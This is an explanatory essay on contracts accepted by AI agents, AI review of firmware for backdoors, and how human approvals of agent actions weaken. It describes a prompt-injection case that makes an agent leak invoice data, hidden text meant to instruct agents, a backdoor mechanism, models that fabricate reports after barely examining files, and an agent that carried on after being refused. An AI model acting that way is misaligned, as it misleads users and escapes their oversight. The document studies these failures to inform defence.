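Under contract law, it mostly doesn't matter whether people understood what they agreed to. Under a rule that American lawyers call the duty to read, a person who outwardly accepts a contract must keep to all its terms, even those they haven't read. English law has a similar rule about signatures. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading it, and the court held her to a clause in small print. Consumer law strikes out some unfair terms, but the bicycle shop owner gets much less of this protection because the purchase is for a business.

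Many scholars regard consent to unread terms as a fiction. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, replies that contract law often binds people who know only part of what they have agreed to. In cases of conscious ignorance, for example, someone who knows there are gaps in their knowledge and goes ahead anyway generally cannot escape the contract later by pleading a mistake.

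The rule applies only if people have a fair chance to notice that there are terms. Courts routinely enforce "clickwrap", where the user has to click to accept the terms, but usually refuse to enforce "browsewrap", where a site merely posts them. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes a middle category, the "sign-in wrap", where a line near the sign-up button states that continuing means agreeing.

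American courts decided several such cases in 2026. An Indiana court enforced terms that a customer had accepted at a Bitcoin machine while being scammed, the law firm Proskauer reports. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) says that two appeals courts reached opposite results on websites with linked terms because one of the links was not conspicuous enough.

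The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, describes two rulings from October. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, customers complained that the company had used automatic renewal to trick them into paying for its chatbot. The court refused to apply the arbitration clause in the company's terms, because the notice was in muted text at the bottom of the sign-up page and the user had no reason to read on after clicking "Sign up with email". In *Chen v. X Corp.*, Chen had clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about new terms, and the court held Chen to them. Goldman doubts that "Got It" amounts to acceptance and points out that Chen had no lawyer.

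### When software accepts the terms

None of those cases involved an AI agent. The main American statute on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. It recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person knew about or reviewed the software's actions or the resulting terms. The Act therefore allows the lamp contract to exist, but leaves the content of its terms, including the meaning of "material", to ordinary contract law.

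The drafters knew this rule could be harsh. According to TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*, an early memorandum to them proposed treating the software's acts as the user's own, with defences for malfunction, hijacking, lack of authority and "unpredictable operation". The article also reports that the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin take a strict view today. They argue that because contract law is based on outward behaviour, people who send an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape those contracts by saying they did not know what it did.

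The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under its default rule, the acts of an automated system count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. An article on unexpected actions protects that person if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. This could help a shop whose agent orders 2,000 lamps when the shop has always bought 200. It would probably not help with the renewal clause, because the maker has no way of knowing that the agent described the terms badly.

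Kolt uses agency law, which governs human agents, to ask whether an instruction carries unstated limits and when an AI agent should come back for consent. But an agency relationship depends on an agreement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent consents to act under another person's control and for that person's benefit, but software does not consent. A human buyer who misdescribed the contract could owe the shop compensation. If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, the shop's owner would have to seek compensation from the developer, whose terms the owner has probably not read.

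The most prominent ruling so far treats the agent as a tool. Amazon sued to stop Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from entering customers' password-protected accounts (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Forkast, *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*), which leaves the user responsible for what it does. The case was about access to accounts, so it is only indirect evidence of how courts will treat contracts.

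The British law firm Cripps warns in *Artificial acceptance* (2026) that an AI may accept a seller's terms without asking its user, and that those terms may still bind the user. If the user gave general instructions weeks earlier, it can be unclear which act counts as acceptance, as Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out. The lamp owner has less room to argue because they approved this particular order. Even if an agent goes beyond its instructions, its user may become bound by ratifying the deal, which means accepting it afterwards. According to Forkast, a paper from the American Arbitration Association warns companies of this risk. An owner who puts the lamps on sale may well have ratified the contract.

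Spending limits give little protection here. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* recommends budgets and lists of permitted actions for the most autonomous agents. A budget would stop an order for 2,000 lamps, but it would allow an order for 200 regardless of the contract's renewal terms.

### Whether delegating the reading changes anything

Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept, but that does not settle whether an agent makes a difference, even if the terms bind them regardless. *TOSense* (Chen, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 86% of people spent less than a minute on a site's terms and 93% accepted them despite deliberately unreasonable clauses. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen) reports that the average terms of use grew from 2,086 words in 1999 to 10,562 in 2025, and that platforms change them 1.42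 times a year on average. Reading one set now takes about 45 minutes.

The argument is weaker for contracts like the one for the lamps. People who would never read a website's terms may read a supply contract that ties them in for three years, or pay a solicitor to read it. If they give the job to an agent instead, the agent replaces a human reader.

Even for website terms, an agent could do better than the user did, because it can read 10,562 words in seconds. *Anumati* (2026) argues that agents, unlike people, can check a policy clause by clause every time they act and leave a record that others can inspect. Whether an agent does so depends on how its developer built it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a safety test, treats failure to check as likely enough to need its own category. In one scenario, the user is anxious to secure a flat and has no time to read the lease. The agent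 fails if it signs without reviewing the terms or without warning the user about them.

Users who delegate to an agent may also lose a defence. The court in *Rose* refused to apply the terms because a person would probably not have noticed the muted text. An agent that reads the page's code receives that text as clearly as any other. A company could argue that the agent saw the terms and that its knowledge counts against the user, as a human agent's knowledge generally does. The rulings above do not settle whether this argument would succeed.

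The other difference is what the user believes. Somebody who clicks "I agree" without reading knows that they have not read the terms, and may keep the first order small or ask the seller about returns. The shop owner who is told "terms are standard" has a reason not to take these precautions. TermSight's users also felt that they understood more even though their scores had not improved, despite having the original text beside them. The law offers little relief for such a false belief. A buyer can often cancel a contract if the seller misled them, but here the buyer's own agent made the misleading statement, and the maker's contract was accurate.

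The contract scholar Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, predicts that consumers with AI agents will push companies to write contracts that are stricter about procedure and vaguer about substance. For the lamp owner, that would mean more rules like the one requiring a signed letter and more vague words like "material". An agent that reads the definitions can report the procedural rules accurately, but it can't learn by reading how a court would interpret the vague words.

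## Files that no one can read without a tool

The owner could hire a translator to read the lamp maker's page and a lawyer to read the contract, but nobody can read the firmware without a tool. Like any binary file, it is a series of bytes, or numbers from 0 to 255, whose meaning depends on the software that interprets them. The number 72 can stand for the letter H in a text file, a dark grey dot in a photograph or the start of an instruction to a PC's processor. Even an expert who examines such a file sees a rendering, a version that a program produces for people to read. The agent's report on the firmware also depends on a rendering, which may already contain errors when the agent reads it.

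### From machine code back to source code

Programmers write software as source code, in a language such as C. A compiler turns it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The maker of a lamp will usually publish only the machine code. Analysts study it by working backwards in two stages. The first, disassembly, replaces each instruction with a short readable equivalent and is fairly mechanical. In the second, decompilation, they try to rebuild something like the source code, which involves guesswork.

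In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) show both stages for a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives an attacker control of a machine. They planted it in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the devices on a network. In the step below, dnsmasq searches an incoming network message for an item numbered 224 (e0 in base 16).

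| Form | The same step |
|---|---|
| Machine code | `ba e0 00 00 00 e8 b6 c6 ff ff` |
| Disassembly | `mov edx, 0xe0` then `call 30550` |
| Decompiled code | `FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1)` |
| Source code | `option_find(mess, sz, 224, 1)` |

The source line comes from a related version of the backdoor that runs its command slightly differently. The number 224 appears at every stage, but the name `option_find` is lost, so an analyst has to study `FUN_00130550` as well to work out what it does. Compilation also discards the programmer's comments and much of the information about what kind of data each variable holds. Compilers rearrange the code to make it run faster, for example by merging functions.

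Some names survive because a program has to call standard services by name. Further on, the decompiled code calls `system`, which runs text as a command. The text came from the network message, so anyone who can send that message can control the machine.

### Two tools, two versions

In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran one small function through two decompilers. The function checks five numbers in turn and returns the position of the first that is not greater than zero. Angr produced tidy code that treated the numbers as if they could never be negative, so −3 typically becomes 4,294,967,293 and passes the check. Ghidra produced awkward code that gave the right answers. Someone who chose the more readable version would choose the incorrect one.

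Liu, Huang and colleagues tested five decompilers on 640 small programs and had language models repair the results until they compiled again. With the best pairing of decompiler and model, 22.3% of the rebuilt programs behaved at least partly like the originals, and only 1.2% produced exactly the same output. This is a harsh test, since an analyst can learn a lot from decompiled code even if it doesn't run. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites earlier research that found 15 kinds of defect across four decompilers, so the problem isn't limited to one benchmark.

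An agent that summarises a decompiler's output adds another layer of interpretation. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, a 2026 survey, warns that decompiled code can look plausible and still contain subtle errors of meaning. It also finds little research on checking the code against the original binary, a check that matters more when other software then interprets the code.

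The choice of tool can determine whether the agent has anything to read. When Grabowski and colleagues opened Caddy, a web server written in Go, Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and returned incorrect data. IDA Pro, a commercial tool, loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

### Spreadsheets, PDFs and photographs

Ordinary office files can cause a similar problem, although they look readable. The owner sees what a spreadsheet program or PDF viewer displays, while the agent often works from extracted text.

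| File | What the owner sees | What the agent may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of delivery dates | 31 March 2028 | 46843, the number Excel stores for that date |
| Price list with hidden rows | 20 current products | 25 products, five of them withdrawn |
| PDF with a blacked-out clause | A black bar | The clause, which is still in the file under the bar |
| Scanned PDF | A minimum order of 300 | 800, from an invisible text layer that scanning software added |
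| Photograph of a label | Small print that is legible after zooming in | A reduced copy with blurred small print |

These differences undermine an otherwise sound-looking check, in which an owner who reads English opens the maker's price list and compares it with the agent's report. If the two disagree, the owner and the agent may not realise that they read different versions. Someone could also use these differences to mislead the agent. White text on a white page is invisible to the owner, but extraction software passes it on like any other text, and it could contain instructions to the agent. The agent could find many of these differences by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page, but not hidden rows that the owner never knew about.

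### How much a model helps people read software

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people, half self-described experts and half self-described novices. Each worked on two small programs in IDA Pro, one with a language model's help and one without, and explained in writing how to obtain a secret file from each. They could not run the programs. The researchers scored each explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes taken.

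With the model, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts showed no significant gain. They recognised standard algorithms faster with the model but spent longer on some code specific to the program. Backdoors are usually program-specific code, so the model may help experts least with the code where they most need help. The novices had two years' experience on average, so their gain is weak evidence of what the owner of a bicycle shop could do with the same help.

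Three participants reported nonexistent security flaws that the model had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. These cases amount to about 6% of the 48 sessions with a model, though more people may have followed a false lead and dropped it before writing their explanation. EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, states in an online summary that such false leads affected about 20% of sessions, but the paper does not support that figure. Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 explanations, and half of those 20 came from people who had not used the model.

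The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone and scored the models on seven points of understanding. They compared them with the ten people who had scored the most points per minute on each program.

| Average score out of 7 | Server program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
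| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models scored within a point of the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 and 47 minutes. However, the programs were puzzles of fewer than 500 lines, and some models may have seen the source code in training because it was already public. Real programs are often much larger. Doria and colleagues decompiled popular Windows applications and found that 39.1% of the files were too large to fit in even a million-token context window. The figure for Linux system files was 1.9%.

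Weaker models scored zero in 17 runs. In 12 of those, the model tried no more than twice to examine the program before writing a full and largely invented report. Only models with downloadable weights did this. An owner who received such a report would have no reason to suspect that the agent had barely examined the file.

### Searching for a backdoor

Finding a few hostile lines in a large program is harder than explaining a small one. Grabowski and colleagues tested agents on this harder task with BinaryAudit, a benchmark they presented in February 2026 with the software company Quesma. They planted backdoors in four real server programs and gave the agents the compiled files without the source code. The agents had Ghidra and other free analysis tools, and most tasks required them to locate the backdoor as well as detect it. The researchers had not hidden the backdoors especially well and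 thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. Across all models, 28% of the tests on clean files produced a false alarm, though the rate varied widely. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a ranking of 26 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean files. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% at its standard setting. People who use a commercial agent often cannot tell which setting it uses.

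In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the standard services that a web server's components requested and noticed one that runs commands. It traced the request to a function called `li_check_debug_header` and found the backdoor within five minutes. The function's name was a strong clue, and a real attacker would probably have chosen a less revealing one.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the dnsmasq backdoor even though it found the right function and saw that the function ran a command. It decided that this was normal for dnsmasq, which does run scripts for legitimate reasons, and never checked where the command came from. Models make a similar mistake when they fill gaps in a contract with familiar terms. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error when it reported that an attacker could run commands through a setting for storage times. It cited exact positions in the file, but the source code shows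 that the program only reads that setting as a number. A user without the source code could not tell this detailed false alarm from a real discovery.

The newest models in Quesma's ranking date from early 2026, so its scores don't show the limit of what today's agents can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the security benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Doria and colleagues' results also suggest that current agents would do better than those in the ranking.

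### What "no backdoor found" is worth

Suppose that one firmware file in 1,000 contains a backdoor. This figure is invented, but backdoors are rare in software from ordinary suppliers. If an agent examines 100,000 files, 100 will have a backdoor and 99,900 will not. The table applies the measured rates to these files. The false alarm rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, where the model cleared the eight clean files in about 75% of its attempts.

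| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Backdoors missed, out of 100 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| Clean files flagged, out of 99,900 | 24,975 | 16,983 | 0 |
| Chance that a cleared file has a backdoor | 1 in 1,470 | 1 in 1,627 | 1 in 1,851 |

Before the agent checked the file, the chance that it contained a backdoor was 1 in 1,000. A clean report from Claude Opus 4.6 lowers that chance to about 1 in 1,500. The report will nearly always be correct, but mainly because backdoors are rare. An agent that cleared every file without opening it would be correct 99.9% of the time.

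The false alarm rate matters more when the agent raises an alarm. Only about one in 510 of the files that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged would contain a backdoor, so an owner who acted on every alarm would refuse many sound updates. GPT-5.2 Codex would flag only files with backdoors if its false alarm rate were really zero, but eight clean files are too few to establish that. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

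A higher catch rate would make clean reports more informative. With a catch rate of 95% and no false alarms, the chance that a cleared file has a backdoor would fall to about 1 in 20,000. A second model may also find some of what the first one missed. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.3-codex-xhigh* shows that GPT-5.3 Codex always found one dnsmasq backdoor and never found another. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes missed the first but found the second every time. Five of the 19 backdoor tasks were solved by neither model.

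These calculations assume that the next backdoor will be about as hard to find as those in the test. But an attacker can run the same public models on a malicious file and keep changing it until none of them flags it. The catch rate for that file would then be close to zero, and a clean report would be almost no evidence that the file is safe.

### Documents that an agent edits

Agents also change files, and a user who cannot read a file's format cannot easily tell what changed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures these changes with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. All the files are text, so anyone can open them, but most people could not judge whether a description of a crystal or a weaving pattern was still correct.

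The method resembles back-translation. A model receives an instruction and later its reverse. For example, it is told to split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, and then to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and wrote software for each field to compare the resulting contents with the original. In a recipe, reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers it a lot.

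| Content preserved | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Around 80% of the damage came suddenly, in pairs of edits that each caused a drop of at least ten points, while other pairs left the document almost intact. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore has little assurance about the next one. The strongest models also tended to alter content more than delete it, which is harder to notice because the document keeps its length and shape.

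Of the 19 models, 17 preserved at least 98% of Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models preserved less of larger documents. Four of the models scored about six points lower on average when given basic tools for editing files and running code. In a small trial with pictures, no model preserved more than about 30% after 20 edits.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems add checks the benchmark left out. Few users would ask for 20 sweeping edits without looking at the document, and newer models may do better, given how much GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o in 16 months.

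A simple defence is to keep the original file. If it is a text file, comparison software can list every difference between it and the edited version, even if no one understands the format. If the user asked the agent to change one price and 40 lines differ, something has gone wrong. The list is much less useful after an edit that reorganises the whole document, because almost every line has moved.

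### Checks that do not require reading

Several long-established checks work on a file's bytes or on what happens when it runs, so they are as useful to the shop owner as to an expert. Most of them guard against someone swapping the file for another. Grabowski and colleagues mention that state-backed attackers recently replaced genuine copies of Notepad++, a text editor, with infected ones.

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single byte produces a different code. The owner's computer can calculate the checksum of the downloaded firmware and compare it with the one the maker published. If the maker's website hosts both the file and its checksum, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both, so it is safer to get the checksum from another source, such as a printed manual.

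A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The maker signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can test the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls only the website cannot sign a new file with the maker's key. The owner still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. Software usually relies on a certificate for this, in which an organisation that checks identities vouches for the key holder's name.

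For a reproducible build, the maker publishes the source code and the exact compiler settings. Other people then compile the code and check that they get the same file, byte for byte. Sandboxing means running a file on an isolated machine, real or simulated, and recording what it does.

| Check | What a pass shows about the lamp firmware | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is the one that the checksum describes | Whether the maker published that checksum |
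| Signature | Someone with the secret key signed exactly this file | Whether a thief had the key, and whether this version suits these lamps |
| Publisher identity | An outside organisation linked the key to a company name | Whether the company is honest, or is the one that made the lamps |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the published source code | Whether the source code and the compiler are safe |
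| Isolated run | What the firmware did during the test | What it does later, or under other conditions |

The first three checks don't protect the owner from the manufacturer. Grabowski and colleagues note that routers often have hidden administrator passwords in their firmware so that the manufacturer can fix problems remotely, and anyone who discovers the password gets the same access. Such firmware would still have a correct checksum, a valid signature and a genuine publisher.

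A reproducible build could help here, because it lets outsiders confirm that the source code they inspect matches the product. They may not have to read all of the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in new releases. For versions of the programming language PHP that differed by about 2.1 million lines, Lily's reports averaged 11 lines. Somebody still has to understand those lines, and the lamp maker may not publish its source code.

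Running a file in isolation can reveal obvious misbehaviour, but finding none is only weak evidence that the file is safe. BinaryAudit includes the dnsmasq backdoor, which does nothing until a message containing item 224 arrives, and a "time bomb", which waits until a set time. Lamp firmware may not run properly without the lamp.

Who carries out the check also matters. If the agent reports "signature valid", the owner must trust that statement too, and approving the install command would not show what the file does. A lamp that refuses any firmware without the maker's signature avoids this problem, because the check happens whether or not the agent remembers it or reports it correctly. The owner can also have the agent install the firmware on one lamp and try it for a week before updating the other 199. This will catch a file that stops the lamps from working, but not a backdoor that stays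 inactive during the trial.

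## What an approval is worth and how it weakens

When a shop owner clicks "approve" under "terms are standard, ready to order", they buy 200 lamps, commit the shop to a contract and allow new firmware to be installed. An approval like this can be weak because the user has stopped reading requests closely, or because they couldn't judge the request even if they read it closely. Asking for approval less often may fix the first problem, but it doesn't fix the second.

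### Conditions of a meaningful approval

An approval is meaningful if the user knows what will happen, understands why the agent proposes it, can refuse, and approves the same action that the agent then carries out. The lamp order fails most of these conditions. The owner knows that the agent will buy lamps, but not that the shop can't return them. The agent writes "Terms are standard" without giving a reason. The owner is asked to approve only an order, but the agent also installs firmware. The owner can refuse, but the message gives them no reason to.

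Even an accurate description of the next step may not tell the user what will happen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request is accurate and the user has already approved the recipient, but sending the file breaks the user's one restriction. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the same problem in long tasks, where a user might approve 47 operations without learning what they will lead to.

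A refusal also has to limit what the agent does next. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents. One of them had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Developers build agents to try another approach when one is blocked, so rejecting a single command may not stop the agent from pursuing the plan behind it.

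Banks have long tied consent to an exact action. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a European payment rule, requires payment providers to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate a confirmation code specific to both. A code for paying £400 to the lamp maker therefore can't authorise £4,000, or a payment to anyone else. This protects the shop against a swapped payment but not against a bad bargain, and in the lamp order the amount and the payee are both correct.

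Engineers who work on digital signatures call the equivalent principle "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that it can never be literally true, because the signer sees only one possible representation of the document's bits. Some signers do not see even that. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how people in Estonia sign documents through a web browser. The service provider supplies a hash, a checksum of the document, and the signer cannot verify which document it came from. Through this practice, known as blind signing, a provider could get people to sign something they would have refused.

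In February 2025, thieves stole funds from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit even though several people had to sign before funds could leave the wallet. Each signer saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers could not properly read it on the devices they used to approve it. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same misleading display.

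### Fatigue and inability

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to each request as requests pile up. A programmer who has clicked "yes" all afternoon may approve a command that deletes a database, even though they know what the command does and would have refused it that morning. The shop owner, however, is unable to spot the problem and would approve the lamp order even if it were the only request that day, because nothing in the message indicates the returns rule.

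One way to tell fatigue from inability is to imagine that the request was the only one that day. If the user would then have judged it correctly, the cause was fatigue. A tired user's catch rate falls because they refuse almost nothing, while the catch rate of a user who is unable to judge the request stays equal to their false alarm rate however hard they look. An agent that asks half as often gives the programmer more time to check each command, but the extra time doesn't help the owner, who can only reread "terms are standard".

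### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

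A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same product sometimes asks users to approve a plan before it starts work, and they reject 39% of those plans. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. They may also reject plans more freely because the agent can revise them. The difference suggests that people do object when they understand a request and it concerns their own goals.

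To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

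The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

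The table applies the formula for the share of approved actions that are wrong to these rates. It assumes that 5% of proposals are wrong and that each reviewer refuses 3% of the sound ones, roughly the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are then wrong, and each reviewer refuses 285 of the 9,500 sound ones.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong proposals stopped, out of 500 | Share of approved actions that are wrong |
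|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 25 | 4.9% |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 68 | 4.5% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 85 | 4.3% |
| Automated check | 89% | 445 | 0.6% |

With no review, the share would be 5%, so the testers' approvals barely improve on it. Using the earlier figures for the lamp order, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong orders prevents about £14 of expected loss per order and gives up about £6 of expected gain. After 50 prompts, the reviewer prevents £5 and still gives up nearly £6, slightly worse than approving everything. Changing the assumed false alarm rate has little effect on the last column. Anthropic had earlier measured a rate of 0.4% for its automated check on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, and using that rate still leaves the share of wrong actions at about 0.6%.

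### How far the tester study reaches

Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default. The company gains if customers let its agent run longer without interruption. Anthropic says business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. In October, it extended the new default to most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, so the decision now affects people who are not programmers.

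The testers were also working outside their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a programmer whose own database is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" with them, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The rejection rates of 17% early on and 5% later also come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have worked fastest and read least.

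Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade how harmful agents' actions were in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have given their agents different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in general.

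The planted commands were visible and readable to people with the testers' background, so the study measures attention to readable requests. Applying its results to a page in Japanese or a firmware file is an inference. The shop owner might do worse than the testers, because even a careful reading of "terms are standard" wouldn't reveal the returns rule. The owner might also do better, because an order for 200 lamps is rarer than a shell command and involves the shop's own money. The safest conclusion is that people often miss even readable warnings of danger, so their approval of unreadable material should not be trusted by default.

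The automated check's 89% doesn't apply to the lamp order either. As Anthropic first described it, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material that its tools return. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page can manipulate the check. In the lamp order, such a check would receive a request for 200 lamps followed by an order for 200 lamps. It would have no basis for blocking the order, because its input wouldn't include the maker's page.

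### How attention wears off over months

Attention can also decline over a much longer period than one session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

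Some of the rise in approvals may be justified trust, because reviewers could have learned that the agents were good. The agents received updates during the seven months of the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They consider habituation more likely because reviewers also commented less. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

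Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues describe much the same thing. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all began to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test.

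In the survey that followed, about 48% of the 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate their diligence. 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Checking these requests more closely is sensible on a computer, but an unremarkable request to accept a supplier's terms would not prompt the extra care.

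Older research on security prompts found similar habits. Studies that Salerno and colleagues review found that people paid limited attention to Android permission screens and understood little of them, and that people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues add that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, but that how well browser warnings work depends strongly on their design. Fatigue thus seems to be partly a design problem, and rarer or more distinctive prompts may restore some attention.

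### Wrong approvals without fatigue

People approve harmful actions even in experiments with so few requests that fatigue is unlikely. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Half of the actions were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use, and many were harmful only in light of earlier steps, like the file for the auditor. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests. They approved 24% when the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and the relevant history, organised around the consequence of the action.

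With the fuller prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, participants found the task more demanding, and they refused 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%. They still did better, because they had evidence to judge by. Only 20 people used each version of the prompt, so the exact rates are uncertain. All of them could also read the evidence, unlike the shop owner faced with a page of Japanese.

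Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly tested whether fewer prompts help. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

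| How the agent asked | Average number of prompts | Overreaching requests approved, when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Only when a model thought it necessary | 10.0 | 46% |
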